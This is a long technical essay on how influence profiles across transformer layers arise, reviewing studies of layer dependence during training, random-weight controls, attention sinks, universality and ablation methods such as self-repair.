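The same number comes from comparing the outputs of four runs. With both layers the output is 1.95, with layer 1 alone it is 1.5, with layer 2 alone 1.2, and with neither 1. Then 1.95 − 1.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.25. This version extends to larger groups. If F(S) is the output when only the layers in the set S run, in their usual order, the part that needs all of layers 1, 2 and 3 is

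```
U(1,2,3) = F(1,2,3) − F(1,2) − F(1,3) − F(2,3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F(none)
```

Each layer belongs to two of the pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes its individual effect twice, and the formula adds it back once. For a set T of k layers, the general rule is

```
U(T) = Σ (−1)^(k − |S|) × F(S)      over all subsets S of T
```

where |S| is the number of layers in S. Game theorists use the same formula, which they call the Harsanyi dividend, to find what a coalition earns beyond anything its smaller coalitions can explain.

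Most of this sum cancels. What remains is a set of alternative versions of the last layer's write, each computed after a different selection of the earlier layers. Kim and Lim therefore divide by the size of the write that the last layer actually makes:

```
Û(T) = ‖U(T)‖ / ‖last layer's write when all the other layers in T have run‖
```

The toy model's third layer writes 0.1h, where h is its input. It writes 0.195 after both earlier layers, 0.15 after layer 1 alone, 0.12 after layer 2 alone, and 0.1 after neither. The joint term is 0.195 − 0.15 − 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.025, or about 13% of what the layer writes when both earlier layers are present. Because layer 3 only scales its input, all of its three-way dependence comes from the interaction between layers 1 and 2.

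Û is a ratio of sizes, and Kim and Lim warn against treating it as the share of a write that joint computation explains. It can exceed 1, because the alternative writes may point in different directions and fail to cancel. To follow a model through training, they divide its value at the last checkpoint by its value at a baseline checkpoint:

```
R_k = Û(last checkpoint) / Û(baseline checkpoint)      for groups of k layers
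```

A ratio of 1 means that training left the dependence where it started.

### Seven models during training

Kim and Lim studied five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, all of which have released checkpoints from throughout training. They ran each checkpoint on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed Û for every group of two to six neighbouring layers. They averaged over tokens, then took the geometric mean over all groups of the same size.

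| Model | Layers | Û for pairs, baseline → last | R_2 | Û for groups of six, baseline → last | R_6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 1.76 | 0.02 → 0.98 | 47.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 1.62 | 0.06 → 1.38 | 23.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.35 → 0.58 | 1.66 | 0.02 → 1.23 | 60.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.02 → 0.81 | 52.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 1.80 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 64.4 |
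| OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 2.05 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 16.5 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 1.71 | 0.03 → 0.37 | 14.1 |

The ratio was above 1 in all 35 combinations of seven models and five group sizes. At baseline, each layer added to the group cut the joint term roughly in half. By the last checkpoint, the joint term no longer declined as groups grew, and in every model except Amber it was higher for groups of six than for pairs.

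Kim and Lim plot the full course of training for only one model, Pythia-1.4B. Its ratios stayed near 1 for every group size until it had processed 2.1 billion tokens, and then rose. They conclude that the dependence forms in a particular phase of training and is not a by-product of the weights drifting away from their starting values.

The Pythia checkpoints start at initialisation, but the earliest OLMo checkpoint in the study had already seen 4 billion tokens, by which point Pythia-1.4B had moved away from its baseline. Amber also lacks an initialisation checkpoint. The ratios for OLMo and Amber could therefore understate the effect of training, though probably not by much, since their early values are close to those of untrained Pythia models with the same number of layers. The study follows Pythia only to step 64,000 of 143,000, so its last Pythia values are not those of the finished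 models.

### What the untrained network already has

For neighbouring layers, Û is almost the same as the relative change that Csordás and colleagues measured when they skipped a layer, except that Kim and Lim averaged over tokens instead of taking the maximum. The baseline column therefore shows roughly the relative change that skipping a layer in an untrained model would cause in the next layer's output. The values are 0.30 to 0.43, well above zero, because skipping a layer changes the next layer's input, and even a layer with random weights responds to its input.

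The architecture accounts for these starting values well. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, and their baselines agree to two decimal places for every group size, although the larger model's residual stream is twice as wide. The two 32-layer Pythia models also match. The pair values are close to what the 1/√l decline predicts for equal-sized random writes, with geometric means of about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28 in stacks of 16, 24 and 32 layers.

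Models that started out the same then diverged during training. The dependence among groups of six layers rose from 0.02 to 0.81 in Pythia-2.8B and from 0.02 to 1.40 in Pythia-6.9B. Training roughly doubles the dependence between neighbouring pairs, but nearly all of the dependence among five or six layers appears during training. The view of a residual network as a collection of nearly independent refinements fits these models better before training than after.

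Compounding accounts for part of the increase in the very large ratios for big groups. If every layer multiplied its input by a matrix, U(T) would be the single route that passes through all the layers in T, the longest of the routes that Veit and colleagues counted. Its size relative to the last write would be roughly a product of k − 1 factors, one for each earlier layer, so a moderate rise in every factor would produce a large rise in the product. Amber's pair ratio of 1.71, compounded over five factors, gives 14.6, and its measured ratio for groups of six is 14.1. OLMo's ratio of 16.5 is well below the 36 that compounding would give. Only the Pythia models exceed their compounded values, all by a factor of more than two. Pythia-1.4B reached 60.8, where compounding gives 12.6. Real layers are not linear, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that stronger pairwise dependence could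 account for the growth in Amber and OLMo.

Û can also rise without a later layer becoming more responsive. Suppose training doubles the toy model's first write, from 0.5 to 1, and leaves layer 2 unchanged. Layer 2 now receives 2 and writes 0.8, compared with 0.2 when layer 1 is missing. The joint term divided by layer 2's write rises from 0.56 to 0.75, although layer 2 still applies the same formula. Kim and Lim acknowledge that their normalisation doesn't correct for the size of earlier writes, which does change during training.

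### Where the dependence sits and what it does

An influence profile describes how influence varies with depth, but R_k averages over depth, so it could double because of changes in the early layers, the late ones, or all of them. Kim and Lim give more detail for Pythia-410M, where the joint term for groups of three to six layers became concentrated in a band in the early interior of the stack. This loosely resembles Llama 3.1 70B, in which later layers depend mainly on writes from the first half.

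The position of the band differs between models. At the end of training, the group of four layers with the largest joint term was layers 3 to 6 in Pythia-6.9B and layers 27 to 30 in Amber-7B. Both models have 32 layers, the same residual stream width and nearly identical baselines. However, this difference is not good evidence against a fixed architectural profile, because the two model families differ in block design as well as training data. The location in Pythia-6.9B also varies with group size, since its strongest group of three was layers 15 to 17.

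To test whether the joint term affects predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted U(T) from the residual stream after the last layer of a group and let the remaining layers run as usual. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Removing the joint term raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector in all 35 combinations. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint term multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector doubled it. Some other margins were small. For groups of five, removing the joint term multiplied perplexity by 6.4 in Pythia-410M and 3.9 in OLMo-1B, compared with 5.9 and 3.6 for the random vector.

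This shows that the joint term is more than an algebraic remainder, but not that joint computation matters more than other computation. A random direction is a weak control because the stream has more than a thousand dimensions and a random vector is spread thinly over all of them, whereas anything a trained layer writes probably lies in directions that later layers use. A stronger control would remove a part of the last layer's output that is as large as the joint term but doesn't depend on the other layers in the group.

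Kim and Lim also removed whole blocks of two, three or four neighbouring layers and compared the damage with the size of each block's joint term. Blocks with larger joint terms tended to do more damage when removed, though the rank correlations, positive in all 21 comparisons, ranged from 0.05 to 0.94. This loosely connects their measure to the damage curves in earlier work. In Pythia-1B, however, removing layers 1 and 2, the pair with the smallest joint term, raised perplexity from 30 to 233, while removing the pair with the largest raised it only to 91. A layer can be vital because of what it writes on its own, even if the next layer responds to it only weakly. Sensitivity to removal and dependence between layers may have different causes, so evidence that training creates one is not necessarily evidence that it creates the other.

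The older way to find redundant layers is to look for neighbouring layers with similar representations. Kim and Lim found that similar pairs tended to have smaller joint terms in all seven models. In Amber, however, similarity did not predict which blocks were safe to remove, while the joint term was still somewhat predictive.

The study does not measure dependence between distant layers, because every group consists of neighbours, but in Llama 3.1 70B some of the strongest direct effects are between layers that are far apart. Each model also comes from a single training run, so the results show that training changed these seven networks, but not how much the outcome would differ with another seed. Kim and Lim are also cautious about the mechanism. Dependence between layers may give a model new abilities, or it may develop because hard predictions require several steps in sequence. Their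 experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Random weights as a control

Other researchers have compared trained transformers with untrained copies with random weights, using measures that have little in common with Û. The copies serve as a control because they have the same architecture but have learned nothing.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of the residual stream after each layer in five pre-norm language models of similar size, each with 32 layers. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent features needed to tell nearby texts apart. In all five models, it rose to a peak partway through the layers and then fell. The untrained models had no such peak, and across checkpoints from Pythia's training, the profile became higher and more sharply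 peaked.

The peak ran from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, but from layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT-6.7B. A 32-layer pre-norm stack evidently doesn't determine where the peak falls, though OPT also differs from the others in other details, including how it encodes token positions. Cheng and colleagues then gave the trained models text with the words shuffled, and the dimension stayed low throughout the stack. The weights hadn't changed, so the profile depends on the input as well as on training.

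Trained and randomly initialised models also differ in their individual neurons. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the activity of single MLP neurons could predict 576 properties of a text, such as which sense of a word it used or whether a factual claim was correct. The best neurons in T5 and Switch Transformer, two models from Google, predicted these far better than the best neurons in randomly initialised copies. Training produced a trend across layers for only one type of function. Neurons that could predict the labels of standard language tasks were better in higher layers, while those for word sense and factual knowledge were about equally good at every depth.

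*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) reports that a score for layer specialisation rose from about 0.1 at initialisation to between 0.5 and 0.6 within 5,000 training steps. The rise was similar in models trained to predict the next token and in models trained to fill in masked tokens, although their scores diverged later. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports that the layers' Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in a layer's input affects its output, line up across layers and tokens in trained language models but not at initialisation.

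The cleanest version of the control uses a model that doesn't process language. TabPFN-3 is a transformer that predicts missing labels in a table from the labelled rows. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the effective dimensionality of its row vectors, the number of principal components that account for 90 per cent of their variance. Across the model's 24 main layers, this number rises early, stays high and then falls near the output.

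Gong and colleagues repeated the measurement on four datasets after replacing the learned weights with random ones. In the trained model, effective dimensionality grew by a factor of 2.88 to 7.50 from the first layer to its peak, then shrank by a factor of 2.09 to 3.33. With random weights, both factors were exactly 1.00 on every dataset. The result was the same when they randomised only the 24 main layers and kept the trained components around them, so scrambled inputs cannot explain it. The measure counts whole components, so it could have missed smaller changes, and Gong and colleagues limit their claim to the settings they tested.

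They also varied the number of layers in a much smaller model of the same type. With three or four layers, effective dimensionality expanded but never contracted, while with five it did both. The trajectory only moved between one and two components, but the result suggests that training needs enough layers to produce the full pattern.

TabPFN-3 bears on the influence profile only indirectly, because it is a tabular model and effective dimensionality measures how its vectors spread out, not the effect of skipping a layer. Intrinsic dimension and the neuron tests don't measure that effect either. Together, these controls still make it very hard to argue that stacking transformer layers automatically gives each depth distinct properties. Among the studies here, only Kim and Lim's measures how one layer's absence affects another, and it is also the only one in which the untrained network shows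 a substantial effect.

### What an untrained network cannot show

All of these results are compatible with the architectural explanation. An untrained network hasn't learned a task, so its layers don't build up a good prediction that removing one of them could make worse. The architectural explanation is about networks that have learned to do something well, so a flat profile in an untrained network doesn't contradict it.

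"Training creates the pattern" can mean that the pattern is absent until training produces it, or that different training could have produced a different pattern in the same architecture. Comparing a trained model with a randomly initialized copy can establish only the first, because the untrained copy would lack the pattern even if every successful training run of that architecture had to produce it.

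Attention sinks show that training can produce a similar pattern. In most language models, many attention heads place a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small models with the Llama design and found that sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after one or two billion tokens. Someone comparing the trained models with their initial weights would therefore have attributed the sinks to training.

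However, the cause lies at least partly in the architecture. Standard attention uses a softmax, which forces each head's attention weights to add up to 1, so a head must assign all of its weight even when no token is useful to attend to. When Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid without this constraint, sinks did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a sink is unavoidable for one task. In this task, each sequence starts with a token that carries no content and has one trigger token later. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, at the trigger and zero at every other position.

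The argument for a single attention layer is roughly that the weights at an ordinary position must add up to 1 while the output is zero. If the layer mapped the content tokens to zero, it would have nothing to average when the trigger arrives, so it must instead put nearly all the attention on the empty first token. This holds for any softmax attention layer that solves the task accurately enough, whatever optimiser or data produced its weights. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructed a layer that solves the task with no attention on the first token, by replacing the softmax with a ReLU, which doesn't force the weights to add up to 1.

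Softmax creates the need for a sink in tasks of this kind, but training influences where sinks form and how many heads have one. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, 15 per cent of heads had a sink in a model trained without weight decay, compared with 41 per cent when weight decay was 0.5. Lower learning rates made sinks weaker and delayed their formation, and changes to the training objective could move them to other positions.

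No proof like Ran-Milo's supports the architectural explanation of influence profiles. Such a proof would have to show that any pre-norm transformer that predicts text well must have robust middle layers or weakly connected late layers. The variance argument describes only untrained networks, and Kim and Lim's later checkpoints have moved well away from its prediction.

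## What recurrence across training runs can and cannot show

A third view is that architecture and training produce the influence profile together. Kim and Lim come close to this view, because they credit training with organising the depth that the architecture supplies.

The joint view also explains why separate models look alike. If the architecture makes early layers the better place for reusable features, and training moves each model towards arrangements that improve its predictions, models that share an architecture and most of their training recipe could develop similar profiles, even though neither factor alone would determine them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, make a similar comparison with biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods evolved eyes independently.

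All three views predict that today's models will have similar profiles. How much this similarity helps us choose between the views depends on how the models otherwise differ.

### Three meanings of "artefact of training"

People who call a profile an artefact of training may mean that it is an accident of one run, so that another seed, with everything else unchanged, would have given a different profile. They may instead mean that it comes from a training recipe many runs share. Every seed would then give the same profile, but a different objective, dataset or optimiser would give another one in the same architecture, even if the model predicted equally well. Or they may mean that the task requires it, so that any learner capable of the task would develop it.

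A comparison with untrained networks cannot separate these three possibilities.

Fu and colleagues' experiments on addition show the difference between a solution that the task requires and one that arises by accident. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters from scratch, using a tokenizer that gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. In one version of the task, numbers had up to nine digits and could span several tokens. Each token of the answer is then a sum, including any carry, modulo 1000, so the model has to work with remainders. With both optimisers they tried, AdamW and Muon, a linear classifier could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly from its embedding.

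In the other version, every number and every sum fitted into one token, so the task didn't require remainders. The structure of the embeddings varied with the optimiser and the seed, and the classifier stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model trained from one seed eventually learned to add numbers it hadn't seen, and the model trained from the other never did. The architecture was the same throughout, though there were only two seeds for each optimiser. How similar the results are across seeds evidently depends on how tightly the task constrains the solution, and it is unclear how tightly predicting text constrains an influence profile.

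Whether a task requires a particular mechanism can also depend on the architecture. In Ran-Milo's proof, a softmax attention layer needs an attention sink to solve the task, while a ReLU attention layer does not. This is the clearest example of the joint view, because the sink is required only by the combination of the task and softmax.

### The universality hypothesis

Before the work on influence profiles, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which they called universality. A feature here is a property of the input that a network detects, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

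Olah and colleagues found neurons that detect curves in four image classifiers of different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Only ResNetV2-50 has a residual stream, so residual connections cannot be the reason for the curve detectors. But all four are convolutional networks trained on photographs, so a shared architectural feature and shared data are both possible causes. Olah and colleagues described their evidence as anecdotal.

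They also warned that two highly correlated features, such as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, can still differ in important ways. Likewise, two models whose influence profiles fall at the same depth may be computing different things there.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

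Chughtai and colleagues tested weak and strong universality on small networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. One group consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. They found that the networks represented the elements as matrices, multiplied the matrices, and read off the answer. This method appeared in both multilayer perceptrons and transformers trained on seven groups. Several sets of matrices would work, though, and across 50 random seeds the networks differed in which sets they learned and how many. They count the shared method as evidence for weak universality and these differences as evidence against strong universality.

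Neither form of the hypothesis specifies a cause. Strong universality concerns models "trained in similar ways", so if it held for influence profiles, a shared training recipe could explain the agreement as well as a shared architecture could. Weak universality would also allow the profile to recur while the underlying circuits differ, because a profile reduces each layer to one number, and very different sets of attention heads and neurons can produce the same number.

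### What agreement rules out

Changing the seed changes a model's initial weights and often the order of its data, so agreement between seeds is good evidence that a result is not an accident. If the main drop in a profile were equally likely to fall in either half of the stack by chance, five independent runs would all agree on the half only one time in 16. But every run uses the same architecture and training recipe, so agreement between runs cannot show which of the two is responsible.

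A training recipe can affect results even when an experiment holds it constant, but the effect is then easy to miss. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many copies of small GPT-style models and kept most training settings fixed so that they could study stability across seeds as an outcome of the architecture. When they replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, attention heads were more stable across seeds in the deeper models, although the least stable layers stayed at about the same relative depth.

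Checkpoints provide much weaker evidence against an accident. Each one inherits its weights from the one before, so the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model all come from a single run. If an accident early in training fixed the profile, every later checkpoint would share it. Agreement between checkpoints does rule out the possibility that the profile depends on exactly when training stopped.

Models of different sizes from one family are separate runs, usually with the same data and much the same recipe. If they agree, the profile doesn't depend on a particular width or number of layers, and it is less likely to be an accident. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on simple tasks, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".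 Models of different sizes tended to use the same method for this task, and they kept using it as training continued, even when different attention heads took over parts of it. This is considerable stability, but the comparison included only Pythia models.

A mechanism that recurs within one model family may not recur in others. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports that Qwen models of different sizes compare numbers using very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads write the relevant information. In models from other families, this information appears much earlier and is spread over many components.

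Different model families are a better test because they differ in data, tokenizers, optimiser settings and some details of architecture. If their profiles agree, none of these differences matters much. However, most families share the pre-norm design, the next-token objective and much of their web text, any of which could explain the agreement.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows how much a shared architecture can contribute to similarity between models before training. The study compared 14 language models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, with 1 as the maximum. The trained models had an average similarity of 0.612. Untrained versions with random weights scored 0.864, so training had made the models less alike. Without the untrained versions, readers might have attributed the trained models'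 similarity to training.

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between trained models is architectural. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the two averages, because training could have replaced the original similarity with a different kind. The averages also provide little direct evidence about influence profiles, since CKA compares representations rather than the effects of removing layers. Both kinds of comparison need an untrained baseline.

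A pattern that recurs across architectures is stronger evidence against an architectural cause than one that recurs within a single architecture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared transformers with Mamba and RWKV models, which carry information along a sequence without standard attention. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints, all three kinds of model passed through similar phases, in which their predictions came to match the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. Standard attention is therefore evidently not necessary for these phases. But a shared architectural feature could still be responsible, since all three use residual blocks with normalised inputs. The phases also describe what the models predict, and different internal mechanisms could produce the same predictions.

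A pattern can recur so widely that it reveals little about any model. Fu and colleagues found that number embeddings vary with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in other kinds of language model, and in much older word embeddings. The same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A researcher who surveyed only transformers could easily have attributed this pattern to the transformer architecture.

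### What disagreement would show

Disagreement can refute a claim more directly than agreement can establish one. If two seeds give clearly different profiles, their shared architecture and recipe together don't determine the profile. Likewise, a difference between model families shows that the features they share don't determine the result. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) reports such a difference for another kind of intervention, whose effect hardly varied with depth in Pythia but tended to grow with depth in OLMo. Such a comparison cannot identify which of the many differences between the two families is responsible.

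An architecture can make some outcomes more likely without guaranteeing any of them, so variation between seeds would not show that the architecture has no influence. In Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs on reorderings, two sets of matrices were especially common and another never appeared. Across all their tasks, transformers consistently learned fewer sets than multilayer perceptrons did. A single run of each architecture would not have reliably shown that difference.

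The disagreement also has to exceed the measurement error. If profiles from ten prompts are noisy, two copies of the same model could appear to differ when tested on different prompts.

### A worked example with two factors

To separate architecture from training, an experimenter has to vary both. Suppose they train models with pre-norm or post-norm, and with a next-token objective or a masked-token objective, in which the model fills in hidden words. For each model, they record the relative depth at which a layer's effect on later layers falls to half its maximum. The numbers in this example are invented. Each entry is an average over five seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02.

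| | Next-token objective | Masked-token objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Post-norm | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change from switching it, and the interaction is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

```
normalisation = ½ × [(0.70 − 0.50) + (0.80 − 0.60)] = 0.20
objective     = ½ × [(0.60 − 0.50) + (0.80 − 0.70)] = 0.10
interaction   = (0.80 − 0.60) − (0.70 − 0.50)       = 0
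```

With this many seeds, the standard error is about 0.01 for each main effect and 0.02 for the interaction, so both main effects are well beyond chance. Switching to post-norm moves the halfway point by 0.20 under either objective. Normalisation accounts for two thirds of the 0.30 difference between the top left and bottom right cells, whichever factor one changes first, so in this case it is clear how much is due to the architecture.

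Now suppose that the post-norm models with the masked-token objective had come out at 0.50 instead of 0.80.

| | Next-token objective | Masked-token objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Post-norm | 0.70 | 0.50 |

```
normalisation = ½ × [(0.70 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.60)] = 0.05
objective     = ½ × [(0.60 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.70)] = −0.05
interaction   = (0.50 − 0.60) − (0.70 − 0.50)       = −0.30
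```

Switching to post-norm now moves the halfway point 0.20 later under one objective and 0.10 earlier under the other. Because the shift depends on the objective, we can no longer attribute a single amount to the architecture, and the average shift of 0.05 later is not accurate for either objective.

Anyone who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would find 0.50 in both and might conclude that neither factor matters. Sun and colleagues made this kind of comparison between BERT and pre-norm language models. The seeds within each cell agree just as closely in the second table as in the first, so adding any number of seeds to the top left cell, where most current language models belong, would not reveal the difference between the two tables.

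Real experiments can produce interactions like this. Fu and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text and tested how well a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With the Muon optimiser, a transformer scored 85.4 and a Mamba-2 model scored 76.7. With AdamW, the transformer scored 72.1 and Mamba-2 scored 80.1. The transformer was ahead by 8.7 points with Muon and behind by 8.0 with AdamW, so its average advantage was close to zero even though the architecture mattered with both optimisers. The reported scores seem to be averaged over repeated runs of the classifier rather than of the training, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

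Even without an interaction, the apparent importance of a factor depends on which models a study includes. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that architectural family was a better predictor of how closely models' representations aligned than training organisation or data source. But *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) cites earlier work in which data overlap and task similarity were the main drivers. Both results could be correct, because data will explain most of the variation if a study's models have similar designs but very different data, and vice versa. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* also cautions that architecture and objective tend to occur with particular data and tasks.

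Architecture and training both matter in both tables, and hardly anyone would deny that a profile needs both. The joint view is more informative if it predicts an interaction between them, because then the profile could not be predicted from either one alone.

### Observations that would favour each view

The strongest evidence for the architectural view would be a profile that stayed the same when researchers changed the data, objective and optimiser, but changed when they altered only the normalisation. The models would need to perform about equally well, since a poorly trained model might have an unusual profile because it had learned less. The strong version of this view has to hold for every successful training recipe, so one well-trained pre-norm model with a clearly different profile would refute it, if the difference held up across seeds and both models were measured in the same way.

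The evidence would favour the training recipe if models with the same architecture and similar performance had different profiles after training on different data or objectives, and if those differences exceeded the spread between seeds. Similar profiles in models with different architectures but the same recipe would also support it. If changing the normalisation had a large effect under one recipe and little or the opposite effect under another, that would favour the view that layer roles depend on architecture and training jointly. If seeds differed from each other about as much as model families do, much of the detail in published profiles would probably be due to chance.

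To find out whether the task requires the profile, researchers would have to change the training task. Kim and Lim suggest varying the number of sequential steps the task requires, or tracking when abilities and dependence between layers each emerge. If the profile changed with the number of steps in several architectures, the demands of the task would be the most likely cause. Csordás and colleagues found that models don't use more of their layers on harder problems, but this doesn't test the effect of the training task, because they varied the problems they gave to trained models, whose weights had already adapted to ordinary text.

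## The case that the measurement shapes the pattern

Part of the measured profile may come from the measurement, whereas in the architectural, training and joint explanations the profile is a fact about the model. Layer skipping puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the experimenter then reduces thousands of changed predictions to one number per layer. Either step could create a difference between layers or hide one. Measuring two models in the same way could make them look alike, and noise could account for differences between training runs.

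### What replaces the missing write

Skipping a layer replaces its write with zeros. Mean ablation uses the layer's average write over many inputs instead, and resample ablation uses its write on another, randomly chosen input. In the toy model from the first section, layer 1 adds half of its input to the stream, and layer 2 adds 0.2 times the square of what it receives. Suppose that the inputs 1 and 3 are equally common, so that layer 1 writes either 0.5 or 1.5. For an input of 1, the normal output is 1.95, and the three methods give very different results:

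| Replacement for layer 1's write | Value | Layer 2 writes | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.75 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 | +0.85 |
| Write from the other input | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | +1.80 |

The methods also disturb the stream by different amounts. If μ is a layer's average write and V is the average squared distance of its writes from μ, the average squared length of the disturbance is

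```
mean ablation       V
resample ablation   2V
zero ablation       V + ‖μ‖²
```

A layer that writes nearly the same vector on every input would look vital under zero ablation and dispensable under mean ablation. Both results would be right, because later layers may need that constant vector even though it carries no information about the input.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablation can produce internal states that no input would ever produce. The model wasn't trained on such states, so it may behave erratically in them. The damage from skipping a layer would then come both from losing that layer's information and from later layers mishandling an unfamiliar residual stream. The mishandling probably varies with depth, since more layers receive the altered stream after an early skip.

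One way to separate the two is to disturb the stream by the same amount without removing anything in particular. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, using an image classifier that combines attention blocks with state-space blocks. They mean-ablated one block at a time, then repeated the test with the components of the resulting change shuffled. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed.

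In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points over the 12 blocks. Disturbances of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another, so the variation in accuracy loss across blocks mostly reflected how fragile each position was.

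This doesn't hold for DeiT-Small, an ordinary 12-layer vision transformer, where the real and shuffled changes differed by up to 8.7 points. The largest difference was in the first layer, where the model lost 10.1 points under the shuffled change but only 1.4 when the attention output was ablated. The residual stream was very sensitive to disruption there, but the model could do without most of what the attention sublayer normally added. Running the same control in a language model would show how much of the first layer's extreme sensitivity depends on what the layer adds to the stream.

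### Self-repair

A layer can also look unimportant because other components compensate when it is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each attention sublayer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit (the score before the softmax) of the model's top answer. They also measured its total effect, which is how far that logit falls under resample ablation when later layers can respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, whereas it should usually be at least as large if later layers simply depended on the missing output.

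Two responses accounted for the gap. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the same answer. Some late MLPs, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed less once the ablated sublayer had stopped raising it. After ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. Dropout could still have made GPT-2 more robust, as Lad and colleagues suggested.

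Such compensation could by itself help produce sensitive ends and a robust middle. Early layers in the study had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct contribution to replace. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tabular transformers. In TabPFN 2.5, performance sometimes dropped sharply just after a skipped layer and recovered in later ones, but typically not when the skipped layer was an early one.

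Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads on ordinary text and defined self-repair as

```
self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and very noisy, and at some tokens the logit rose after the ablation.

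Part of the effect needs no response from any later layer. The final normalisation divides the stream by its scale, S. A head that helps to predict the right token often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its write reduces the scale to S′, and dividing by the smaller number enlarges everything that remains:

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect
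```

If the original logit is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent difference in scale hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that normalisation offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. How often the scale shrinks also depends on the baseline. At the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the scale shrank in every case under zero ablation, in 99 per cent of cases under mean ablation and in 91 per cent under resampling.

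More recent work suggests that the later components may not be reacting to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied this signal by a "dose" λ, where +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. Within that range, the contribution of most of the later units they tested followed a straight line:

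```
contribution = own + γ × λ
```

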